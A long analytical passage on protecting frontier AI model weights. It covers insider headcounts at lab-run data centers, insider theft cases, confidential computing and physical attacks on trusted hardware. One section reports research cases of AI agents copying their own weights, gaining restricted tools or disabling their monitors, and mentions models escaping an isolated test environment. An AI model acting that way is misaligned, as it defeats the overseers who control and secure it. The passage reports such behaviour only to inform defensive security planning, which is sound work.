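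A lab can't simply buy security clearances for its own staff. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process* that a US clearance requires a sponsoring agency and a job that needs access to classified information. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) lets accredited contractors sponsor their own employees for national security vetting. Nevo proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* a US national program for securing AI that would include personnel security. For now, a lab that does classified work for the US government may have some cleared employees, but a technician at a site that holds only commercial models would not normally qualify, because the weights are not classified.

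## Counting the insiders a lab must then employ

At a site it controls, a lab must trust the people who take over the provider's work, so it needs to count the insiders there too. It can count them by job, as it did for rented machines. These insiders are the lab's own employees and the contractors, visitors and software that work under its direction.

### From posts to people

A data center never closes, so any job that someone must be doing at all hours takes several people. If an employee works *h* hours a week and is available for a share *a* of them, after vacation, illness and training, then one post needs

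n = 168 / (h × a)

people, because a week has 168 hours. With a 40-hour week and 84 percent availability, n is 5. A lab that wants eight guards on duty at all times has to employ 40.

The number of repair technicians a site needs depends on how many machines it has. If a large site needs 40 hands-on repairs a day and each takes two technicians two hours, the repairs take 1,120 technician-hours a week, which is enough work for about 33 technicians.

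The table extends this to a whole site. The figures are invented, but the first two rows add up to 95, the number of employees TeraWulf expects at Hawesville, where it probably runs only the buildings. Cluster engineers keep thousands of chips working together on one job.

| Job | People | What they can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guards | 40 | Doors and locks, with no login |
| Power and cooling crews | 55 | Plant rooms, and the racks when a cooling pipe leaks |
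| Hardware technicians | 35 | One rack at a time |
| Network and cluster engineers | 30 | Traffic between machines, and the system that gives them work |
| On-call administrators | 20 | Thousands of machines |
| Control-plane developers | 40 | Every machine that runs their code |
| Security staff | 15 | Signing keys, and the logs of what everyone else did |

Of these 235 people, 95 only run the building, and 140 can either touch the machines that hold weights or change the software on them. The lab should count the two groups separately, because people in the first can't get the weights without a stolen login or help from someone in the second.

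When a lab counts the insiders it must employ, it is most likely to forget the control-plane developers, because on rented machines they work for the provider and the lab never meets them.

Everyone in the technical group except the technicians can serve several sites. A second site of the same size would need another 130 local people, of whom only 35 could touch the machines. Each of the 105 shared staff would then have access to twice as many servers. A lab's first site therefore adds the most trusted parties, whereas a large provider already shares such staff across its whole fleet.

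The table leaves out contractors because their numbers vary so much. A contracting company that sends three people a day but rotates its crews may send 30 different people in a year. All 30 belong on the list, even if the lab escorts them.

Security rules can also increase the number of insiders. The SL5 draft calls for two cleared people in a Red Zone at all times. In a small enclave, where one technician per shift could handle the repairs, that raises the number of technicians from 5 to 10. The lab is probably more secure as a result, since neither technician is ever alone with the machines, but anyone judging the site by headcount would think it had become less safe.

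### Announced jobs

The 800 permanent jobs that Anthropic announced for Texas and New York are spread over at least two sites, so the average is at most 400 per site. TechInformed reports that Fluidstack expects the average salary to be nearly $144,000, which is a slight clue to the mix of jobs. If building staff averaged $70,000 and technical staff $200,000, about 57 percent of the jobs, or roughly 455, would have to be technical to produce that average. Other plausible salaries would put the technical share anywhere from about 40 to 70 percent.

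Several hundred employees seems normal for a very large site whose owner also runs the machines. In 2025, Microsoft said it expected about 500 full-time employees at its new AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and about 800 once it had built a second one there. Meta's original plan for its Louisiana campus promised at least 500 jobs. Companies publish these figures partly to win local support, so they are more likely to overstate them than understate them.

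Job announcements are a poor substitute for a list of trusted parties. They include people who will only handle pumps and transformers, and they usually leave out most contractors, as well as the developers and administrators who work elsewhere.

Construction workers are also treated as temporary. Anthropic expected 2,400 construction jobs, with sites opening throughout 2026. When a campus opens in stages, crews may still be laying cable in one hall while the adjacent hall holds model weights. Until the crews finish, the lab needs the same walls, escorts and searches between them and the machines as it does for any other visitor.

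### Staff who move from providers to labs

Running a large AI site takes skills that few people have, and many of those people work for providers. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI* names three of Anthropic's hires. Brett Rogers had spent six years building data centers at Google, Winnie Leung had more than 20 years there, and Tim Hughes came from the data center developer Stack Infrastructure. Google's head of data center design joined Anthropic in October 2026, according to Udinmwen's *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic* (2026).

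Someone who moves from Google to Anthropic loses their Google accounts and gains Anthropic ones. Anthropic still rents from Google, which will presumably fill the vacancy, so the number of people Anthropic must trust may grow by one. It would stay the same if Anthropic stopped using Google's machines altogether. The new employee also knows how Google's sites work, as the former Amazon engineer in the Capital One case knew how Amazon's did.

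Hiring experienced people helps security, because beginners make the mistakes that thieves exploit. The named hires design and build data centers, which doesn't necessarily require an administrator's account. Nobody has published figures on how many technicians and administrators follow the same path. More than a few probably do, since a new site is likely to be short of experienced people.

### People who were already inside

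A lab must trust its own researchers and engineers wherever the machines are. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a lab needs to cut the number of people authorized to access the weights to the low tens, and moving to its own site does not settle that. More people can probably reach the weights than are authorized to, because a researcher who may run any program on a cluster that holds the weights can often reach the file, even if the lab has only given permission to use the model.

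Outside evaluators joined this group in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had received access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope.

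It is unclear whether either arrangement includes access to the weights. Access like an employee's need not, since Anthropic's own employees need a colleague's approval before they can handle the weights. The lab should ask of evaluators and researchers alike whether they can request access to the weights or run their own code on the machines that hold them. Someone who only reads documents and sends questions to a model does not belong on the list. Goodfire and Transluce study what happens inside models, so they may want more access than that, though a lab can run their experiments for them.

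Six people hardly change the total, and their checks on the lab's work may make other insiders less dangerous. But they add another employer, with its own laptops, hiring standards and staff turnover.

### AI agents with administrator rights

An agent that restarts servers, installs updates or changes network rules needs an account with permission to do so. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that insider risk programs should cover such agents. Their memo, written mainly at Apollo Research, concerns US government agencies and their contractors, but the reasoning also applies to a compute site. Under the definitions they collect, an insider is someone who has authorized access and causes harm with it, intentionally or not. An AI model can meet both conditions, but most of the official rules refer to "a person" and so may not cover it. The SL5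 draft also treats misaligned models as an insider risk.

Pistillo and colleagues list cases in research settings where models tried to copy their own weights to another machine, secretly gain access to restricted tools, or switch off the systems that monitor them. They acknowledge that models may behave differently in real use than in these artificial tests. The models that left OpenAI's isolated test environment in 2026 are stronger evidence that a model can get past a boundary its developer thought was secure.

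The memo overstates the similarity when it calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Employees differ in character, but copies of an agent share the same weights, so a harmful tendency from training may appear in all of them at once, and adding up their separate risks would be misleading. But someone who plants a malicious instruction in the material that one copy reads may hijack only that copy.

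A lab can count AI models as insiders by listing each model once for every distinct set of permissions it holds, then adding the people who can influence it. If an agent acts on repair tickets, anyone who can write a ticket may be able to influence it, including a contractor with no account on the servers. Replacing ten administrators with an agent could therefore shorten the list by fewer than ten entries, or lengthen it.

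Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing a model under adversarial conditions that resemble its actual job, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that still work if the model gets past the tests and the monitoring. Apollo has an interest in the first two recommendations, because it does that kind of testing. The third is the most useful for protecting weights. If an enclave limits outgoing data to a very low rate, an agent inside can't quickly take a large model out, whatever its intentions.

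### Thefts by employees of AI developers

Linwei Ding's job at Google closely resembled one that a lab must fill when it runs its own site. Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024). Between May 2022 and the following spring, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026) says the pages detailed Google's chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but does not mention model weights.

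Google had software to detect confidential data leaving the company, but Ding evaded it by changing the format of the material. In December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building entrance, making it appear that Ding was at work rather than in China. According to the indictment, Google noticed a new upload that month, but found the earlier ones only after learning that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. By then, more than 18 months had passed since the first upload.

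A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 the judge upheld the trade-secret counts but threw out the espionage counts, because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the theft would do so (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

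The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description helped Ding's defense against the espionage charges, but it is uncomfortable for a security team, because Google, one of the world's most experienced technology companies, took a year and a half to notice the theft.

The allegations against Xuechen Li, a former engineer at Elon Musk's lab xAI, are more recent and unproven. Li was one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to components across all of the lab's technology, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files to personal storage on July 25, 2025, three days before resigning to join OpenAI. It says its routine security monitoring found the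 copying on August 11, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*.

That is a delay of 17 days, far shorter than Google's. Someone could still have sent out a trillion-parameter model in that time at 1 megabit per second, if they had first compressed it 16-fold.

The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. In September 2025 a court temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI, which withdrew its job offer, and Li invoked the right against self-incrimination. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes these events. xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had encouraged Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to take secrets. The judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what the employees did but not what OpenAI did. A second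 dismissal in June barred xAI from amending its complaint again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

The secrets that xAI claims include the source code and architecture of its Grok model, its training methods, and its designs for computing clusters. Beck Reed Riden's summary does not list the weights among them.

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers for allegedly conspiring to steal secrets from Google and other companies. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* says they moved confidential data to unauthorized places, including Iran. It also says that Google's internal security systems detected the activity of one of them, Samaneh Ghandali, and that Google revoked Ghandali's access in August 2023. The case has little to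 do with model weights, since Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) identifies the Google technology as the processor in its Pixel phones.

| Case | What the person took or allegedly took | How the company found out | Latest outcome | Frontier weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding, Google | Over 2,000 pages on chips, network cards and cluster software | A later upload, then a search of old records | Guilty of trade secret theft, now appealing | None mentioned |
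| Li, xAI | Source code and other confidential files | Routine monitoring, according to xAI | No finding that Li stole anything | None mentioned |
| Three engineers, Google and others | Phone processor designs, among other secrets | Google's internal security systems detected one engineer's activity | Indicted in February 2026 | No |

None of these cases is known to involve the weights of a frontier model. One possible reason is that documents and code are much smaller than weights and easier to move unnoticed. They may also be more useful to someone starting a company or a new job. Labs may guard their weights better, or employees may have taken weights without being detected.

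Ding, and Li if the allegations are true, misused access that came with an ordinary job at a company that already had direct control of its data centers. Google, where Ding worked, has run its own for decades, and xAI, where Li worked, also builds its own. For a lab considering its own site, these employers are as relevant as the files that were stolen.

### Know-how

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* why this sort of theft is so hard to prevent. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

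A lab can put its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Many are short enough for an engineer to explain over lunch, so an egress limit doesn't protect them. The RAND report identifies 44 ways insights can leak. The experts it consulted thought that recruiting or deceiving staff, and other routes that don't involve hacking, were highly feasible even for weak attackers. Employees may also give away secrets by accident, for example at a conference.

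Running its own sites doesn't change what a lab's researchers know or whom they talk to. If anything, a lab that builds its own sites creates new secrets. xAI's list of trade secrets includes its methods for cabling, power distribution and cooling, and the company alleges that a finance executive took its data center expansion plan to OpenAI. A lab that rents has less of this knowledge to lose, because much of it belongs to the provider.

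Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so protecting insights requires protecting the weights first. Protecting the weights depends only partly on protecting insights, and a lab can reasonably guard its weights more strictly than its ideas if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

The report's central recommendation is compartmentalization, which means dividing information, people and systems so that few individuals know the whole. According to the report, this would probably hurt productivity more than guarding weights does, because the restrictions have to cover conversations and travel as well as computers. At the two highest levels of protection, a lab might need the government's help. The report describes what each level would take and leaves the choice to the lab.

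### Shrinking the group

Four measures can reduce the number of people who could take the weights, or at least the number who could do so alone. The hypothetical site with 140 technical staff shows the different ways these measures work.

Multi-party approval leaves all 140 people on the list but limits what each can do alone. It is most effective against the administrators and developers, who could otherwise change thousands of machines by themselves.

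**Expiring access** gives people rights for a few hours and then removes them. If each of the 20 on-call administrators needs full rights for ten hours a month, at least one account has those rights for at most 27 percent of the time. Without expiry, all 20 accounts have them all the time. The administrators all still count as insiders, because each can ask for access again. Expiry mainly protects against outsiders, since a stolen password will usually open nothing unless they can also make a convincing request.

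**Compartments** limit each person to some of the models or machines. Dividing the site's staff among four models would cut the list for each model to 35 only if every person could be assigned to a single model. Administrators, control-plane developers and security staff normally look after systems that all four models share. If only the technicians and the network and cluster engineers can be split up, each model still has 75 + 65/4, or about 91, people on its list. To shorten the lists much further, the lab would have to run separate control planes, which would need more administrators.

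A lab can leave technicians out of the insider count if they repair machines without access to the weights. The control plane moves the work to another server, clears the faulty machine's memory and disks, and only then unlocks the rack. Staff elsewhere diagnose the fault with tools that report temperatures and error counts but can't read memory. In the example, this removes 35 people from the count, except for any who can override the lock. This procedure fails when a machine is too broken to erase itself, so the lab has to encrypt the storage and keep the key elsewhere.

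OpenAI also tightened its internal access. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company was dividing information among project groups called "tents" and using fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, staff had to check that a colleague was in the project's tent before discussing the model in shared office space. At first, staff tended to have access to everything or nothing, which helps explain their complaints. OpenAI later gave them access to what they specifically needed.

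The newspaper linked the push to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that OpenAI accused of training a model on answers from OpenAI's models. Tents and fingerprint scans don't prevent that kind of copying, which requires only a customer account, but they are more relevant to a case like Ding's. The public reports describe the rules and some of the complaints, but don't show whether fewer people can now access the weights.

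### Rapid hiring

Labs are likely to adopt these measures while they are growing very fast. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic has discussed securing at least 10 gigawatts of capacity over several years. If the hypothetical site's technical staff doubled within a year, at least half would have been there for less than a year.

The quality of approvals would decline early. Suppose 140 people each make two requests a day and ten colleagues approve them. Each approver then handles 28 requests a day, which would take more than four and a half hours at ten minutes each. Most approvers with other work would start approving requests without checking them. They would also be judging requests from people they had never met, for work they might not understand.

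Permissions tend to accumulate too. A manager setting up a new engineer in a hurry may copy the permissions of someone who has been there for years. Early employees often keep the broad access they needed when the company was tiny, and Li's position at xAI may be an example. xAI says it restricted Grok's code to a small group, limited transfers to outside storage and watched for unusual downloads. Li was in that group, so a smaller one would have helped only if it had excluded Li.

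Departing staff are another weak point when everyone is busy. xAI had departing employees certify that they had returned or deleted its files, and it alleges that Li signed and broke the promise almost immediately. A signature may help in court, but closing accounts and checking recent downloads before an employee's last day gives the lab a better chance to recover the files.

Informal favors can defeat careful rules. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it was harmless, and a team that has worked through several weekends to open a site together will have many people willing to do the same. Doors that check a fingerprint as well as a badge would prevent that favor, but they wouldn't stop an administrator from approving a friend's request without reading it.

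## Keeping the operator out while still renting

A lab that distrusts its provider's staff can use confidential computing to try to make the weights unreadable to them, instead of replacing them. If this works, the staff keep their badges and accounts, but the lab no longer has to trust them. Premise 3 would then be much weaker.

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit but not in use, because chips need the actual numbers to calculate. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for large AI models. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a design for private AI services, explains that the company running an unprotected rented machine can read the memory of a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that may share a server with others).

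### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a lab could serve a trained model on a provider's machines without revealing the weights. Habryka relied on it in the dispute over Anthropic's security policy.

1. The lab encrypts the weights and gives the provider only the encrypted file.
2. One of the provider's servers starts a small program in a protected area, which engineers call a trusted execution environment. The hardware keeps the server's operating system out of that area's memory and disables the debugging tools that could reveal its contents.
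3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it. This signed statement, called an attestation, also includes a new public key that belongs to the program.
4. The program sends the attestation to a key service that the lab controls. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of programs the lab has approved.
5. If everything matches, the service uses the program's public key to encrypt the key to the weights, so that only that program can open it.
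6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area, loads them onto the AI chips and starts answering requests.

The provider's administrators can still copy the encrypted file or switch off the server, but they can't read the weights. A thief might keep the encrypted file, hoping to get the key or break the encryption later.

The lab has to trust the program completely because it handles the readable weights. If the provider builds the program, the lab can't be sure that nobody has added a way to leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want both the lab and the provider to be able to read the source code, build the program separately, and check that the results are identical.

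It also matters who runs the key service. The provider's own service is the easiest option, but someone who takes over the lab's cloud account could change the rules for releasing keys, and the provider could bypass them. A lab can avoid both problems by running the service on its own machine, though it has to build the service well and protect the connection. The strictest option puts the key service inside the protected area, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's 2024 report as effectively requiring this at SL4 and SL5.

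A lab that keeps renting may therefore still want a small site of its own. A locked room with a few servers that hold the encryption keys is much easier to staff than a data center, and the lab can keep those servers disconnected until a machine needs to load the model.

The AI chips complicate the design because they are separate from the server's main processor. Some, including Nvidia's H100, have protected areas of their own. With other chips, engineers have to attach the chip to the processor's protected area, and the weights then travel between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is not completely secure.

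Lost speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle for small systems. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype on an H100 in which protection added just under 1 percent to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs. The leading labs' models are far larger and run on many chips, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Amazon's promise and what NCC Group checked

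AWS goes further and promises that its staff can't see customers' data even if the customer does nothing special. It bases this promise on its Nitro System, a combination of custom cards, a security chip and a very small hypervisor (the software that divides a server among customers). According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory or encrypted storage. Even the most senior operators can do maintenance only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

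AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group in late 2022 to review this design (Redford 2023, *Public Report*). The review supported all seven claims that NCC Group assessed, including that no AWS employee can log in to the servers, that every administrative command requires permission and is logged, and that the servers run only tested and signed software. According to the main conclusion, which AWS quotes, "As a matter of design, NCC Group found no gaps" that would undermine the claims.

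The words "as a matter of design" are an important qualification. According to *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French version of the full report, the reviewers relied mainly on interviews with Nitro's engineers and on AWS's documents, and did no hands-on testing. They also left out the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the physical security of the sites, and could not confirm that the servers matched the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate what NCC Group did when they cite its review as third-party verification of how AWS implements its limits on operators.

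The review is still useful evidence against premise 2. Redford and Kuan found no emergency procedure that would let an administrator bypass the controls, and they concluded that even a malicious Nitro developer could not add unauthorized functions to the system. Quotas also limit how many machines one person's commands can affect. If AWS built what it described, a lab doesn't have to trust AWS's ordinary administrators and support engineers.

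AWS's executives are harder to remove from the list of trusted parties. The company designs Nitro, signs its software and installs it, so a determined leadership could order a different version. Redford and Kuan give no assurance about later changes that AWS might choose or be forced to make. They take some comfort from AWS having no business reason to let employees see customers' data, but that is less reassuring for an AI lab, because Amazon develops competing models.

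Confidential computing splits trust between the cloud company and the chipmaker when they are separate companies. If Intel or AMD makes the processor and signs the attestation, a cloud company that wants to read the weights has to defeat the hardware's protections or get the chipmaker's help. This separation is lost when the cloud company designs the chips itself, as Amazon and Google do for some of theirs.

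### What labs were using by late 2026

Most systems in use by late 2026 aimed to protect customers' prompts. Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems, according to the LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. The Canadian lab Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault product in September 2026, promising to keep customers' data from both itself and the cloud provider (Kerner 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere's *Security Model* lists the infrastructure provider among the parties who could read anything in the server's memory if it were not protected this way. The same protection should hide any model weights in that memory, but Cohere's promise is about prompts and responses.

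*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. It also describes attacks that month on two smaller providers that already sold it, Phala and NEAR AI. Phala had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring system outside the protected area. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but the attacker exploited a flaw in software inside the protected area. A lab that adopts confidential computing could make the same mistakes with its weights.

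In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for tying a model's weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*), so it shows little about how well the standard would work in a data center.

Anthropic serves Claude on three families of AI chips, and the protection available differs among them. Nvidia's chips have supported confidential computing since the H100. Amazon's Trainium servers run on Nitro, and in 2024 AWS said it planned to let customers send encrypted data directly to its Trainium2 chips. Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing as of about April 2026, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Google runs a private service for its own Gemini models on TPUs,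 so it has some way of isolating them, but outside labs may not be able to use it.

Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly that it protects Claude's weights with confidential computing on any of these chips. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, describes the 2025 paper as a step toward a future in which labs can deploy powerful models with such guarantees. In a job advertisement from about August 2026, Anthropic sought someone to build and harden confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors, among other duties. That suggests work in progress, but a company can advertise such a job years before it has a working system, or to improve one it already runs.

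### Physical attacks

Confidential computing is good at stopping administrators, who usually work remotely, but it is much less reliable against someone who can open the server. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial designs for AI chips are not meant to resist physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on the protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a weakness in another company's processor can expose weights on an Nvidia chip.

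The industry has never promised complete protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make reading protected data so difficult that an attack would not be "economically or logically viable". That may be enough for a hospital's records, but a thief who wants model weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train can afford to spend far more on an attack.

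In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used physical access to defeat protections on Intel and AMD processors. TEE.fail also undermined the attestations that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on. The equipment for each attack cost less than about $1,000.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such attacks, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. Intel added that fully protecting memory would make systems considerably more expensive. Nvidia said physical controls could reduce the risk. These answers are reasonable for most customers, who mainly fear hackers and other tenants, but they don't satisfy a lab that wants to stop trusting its provider, because the provider runs the physical controls.

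The attacks required control of the server's ordinary software as well as physical access, so a technician would often need an administrator's help to steal a model. A provider's executive could order both to cooperate, so confidential computing is weakest against Habryka's scenario.

A forged attestation can also make an unprotected machine look protected, wherever it is, so a lab's key service should accept only specific processors that the lab knows are at a particular site. This stops a thief from passing off a processor bought elsewhere as one at the provider's site, but it doesn't help if somebody has tampered with an approved machine.

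Better hardware could solve more of the problem. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt the data they exchange, and resist tampering wherever they hold readable data. They also want protection against programs that leak data by combining permitted operations. A 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, removes the need to trust the main processor, but Thiergart and colleagues expect chip makers to need years to develop such features. A lab that wants these features has to ask for them before the chip maker settles the design.

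### What a renter can check

An attestation identifies the program on a machine, but it doesn't show whether somebody has opened the case or attached something to it. To judge that, the lab would need camera recordings, door logs and a close inspection of the wiring, and the provider normally controls access to all three. AWS doesn't let customers tour its data centers, because each one holds many customers' data, and offers reports from outside auditors instead. Those reports can show that a provider has a good routine for reviewing door logs, but not who was near a lab's servers on a given day.

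Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify a provider's limits on its operators. A large tenant could negotiate for further safeguards, such as a locked cage with its own cameras, seals on the servers and unannounced inspections. With enough of these rights, the lab would have much of the physical oversight it would get from running the hardware itself. A lab that rents capacity in dozens of shared regions is unlikely to get these rights everywhere.

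Checking the software is easier, but people still miss things. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software beneath Phala's and NEAR AI's services, and volunteers do most of the checking. One group had reported since August that some of NEAR AI's control functions required no password, but it missed the two flaws that let the attacker exploit them in November. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw in a third service, Venice. A lab's own security team should do better, since it can study the program before approving it and has strong reasons to, but public code and a valid attestation don't guarantee that anyone has checked the code carefully.

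### Who comes off the list

The table assumes that the lab controls the key service and that the protection works as its makers intend.

| Role | Still a trusted party? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's control-plane administrators and support engineers | No | They can manage the machine but not read the protected area |
| Provider's network engineers | No | They see encrypted traffic |
| Provider's AI agents that maintain servers | No | They have the same limits as human administrators |
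| Guards | Not alone | They could let an attacker in |
| Technicians | Yes, if the lab counts physical attacks | They can open the servers |
| Provider's executives | Yes, for the same reason | They can order staff to give an attacker access |
| Hardware makers and firmware signers | Yes | They create the protection and sign the code beneath it |
| Developers of the program in the protected area | Yes | Their program reads the weights |
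| The lab's key administrators | Yes | They can approve a bad program or change the release rules |

Confidential computing therefore keeps out the people who most worried Premise 2's defenders, those who can reach thousands of machines from a desk. Others on the provider's side must get to individual machines, which takes longer and leaves more chances for somebody to notice.

The lab depends more on the hardware makers. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that an Intel service checks the attestations in Cohere's product. Intel may also make the processor. If someone stole a maker's signing keys, a machine with forged attestations could pass the check at many providers at once, much as a key stolen from Microsoft opened mailboxes at many organizations.

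Key administrators are the lab's own people, and they can be few. Requiring two of them to approve each program would stop any one of them from releasing the weights alone. They also have to remove old programs from the approved list promptly. Otherwise, an attacker could start an outdated version with a known flaw and use it to get the key. An egress limit is still worthwhile, because a flaw in an approved program could let readable weights out.

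### Serving and training

Confidential computing suits serving much better than training. A finished model doesn't change, and the program that runs it may need only occasional updates. Each group of serving chips can get the key to the weights separately. Labs also serve their models from many more sites than they train them at, so protecting only the serving copies would cover most of the sites where a provider's staff might reach the weights.

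A leading model needs several chips working together, and those chips have to exchange data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the AI chip as a single device in their paper and don't cover the links between chips. Hardware makers have started to protect those links. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 chips. A rack that size may be enough to serve a very large model.

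A large training run uses many racks, so the data moving between them would need protection too. Protected areas also suit training poorly, because researchers often change the code and someone must approve the fingerprint of each new version. They disable debugging tools that engineers want when tracing a fault across thousands of chips. A lab could encrypt the snapshots that training saves to disk, but that doesn't protect the copy of the model in memory.

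For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest hiding the weights even from the lab that trains them. One way is to do all the training in protected areas, whose design they leave to other work. The other is to train on tightly secured machines, then encrypt the finished model and immediately destroy the readable copy. The second is closer to current practice, but the weights remain readable throughout training, so the lab still has to trust whoever runs the training site.

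Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company was considering a study of whether confidential computing could cover the entire research and development of a model. In April it announced two other ambitious security projects instead, one to test what its work would be like under extreme security and one to develop a way to verify that answers come from a particular set of weights. No lab is publicly known to have trained a frontier model entirely inside protected hardware.

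### Using the same hardware at a lab's own site

A lab can also use confidential computing to protect its weights from its own site staff. Administrators could restart and update servers without reading the weights on them, and technicians could replace parts without access to the key. The lab would run the key service from another location with a separate team, so nobody who maintains the machines could also approve a new program.

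Running protected machines at its own site lets a lab deal with the main weakness of renting them, which is that the hardware makers leave physical security to whoever runs the site. The lab can watch the cameras, inspect the wiring and require two people to be present whenever a rack is open. Its technicians could still attempt a physical attack, but the lab has vetted them and would see the door records itself.

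Anthropic (2026) seems to be preparing for this kind of responsibility. In October it added physical security at data centers and platform security to the goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It said both mattered more as it built its own data centers and expanded its "bare-metal" deployments, where it runs its software directly on the machines, without a provider's virtualization layer. The roadmap doesn't mention confidential computing.

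## Comparing the arrangements with numbers

A lab that has listed its trusted parties under each arrangement can turn the lists into rough estimates of yearly risk. When the total is small, the formula used earlier to test Premise 1 comes close to a simple sum of the parties' probabilities:

R = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) ≈ Σpᵢ,

where Π multiplies over all the parties and Σ adds them up. The sum always comes out slightly too high, because it counts a year with two exposures twice. A sum of 0.100, for example, means a true R of about 0.095.

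### Why headcount misleads

Counting people would be enough only if everyone had the same *p*ᵢ. It helps to split that probability into two parts:

pᵢ = tᵢ × sᵢ.

Here *t*ᵢ is the chance that this person, or an outsider who has hijacked their account, uses the person's access to attempt a theft, and *s*ᵢ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Motive mainly affects *t*ᵢ, while access and supervision mainly affect *s*ᵢ. A good chance of detection lowers both, because it deters some thieves and lets the lab stop others before the copy is complete.

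Suppose a provider's technician has a *t* of 0.001 and an *s* of 0.01, which gives a *p* of 0.00001. An engineer at the lab, who knows where the file is and may already have permission to use it, might have a *t* of 0.002 and an *s* of 0.5, which gives a *p* of 0.001. The engineer adds a hundred times as much risk as the technician, despite being only twice as likely to be involved in an attempt.

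### A worked example

Every headcount and every risk per person in this example is an assumption.

| Group | Assumed people | Assumed yearly risk per person | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's staff | 2,500 | 0.00001 | 0.025 |
| Lab's researchers and engineers | 75 | 0.001 | 0.075 |
| Staff of the lab's own site | 300 | 0.00005 | 0.015 |
| Outsiders who remain at that site | 200 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

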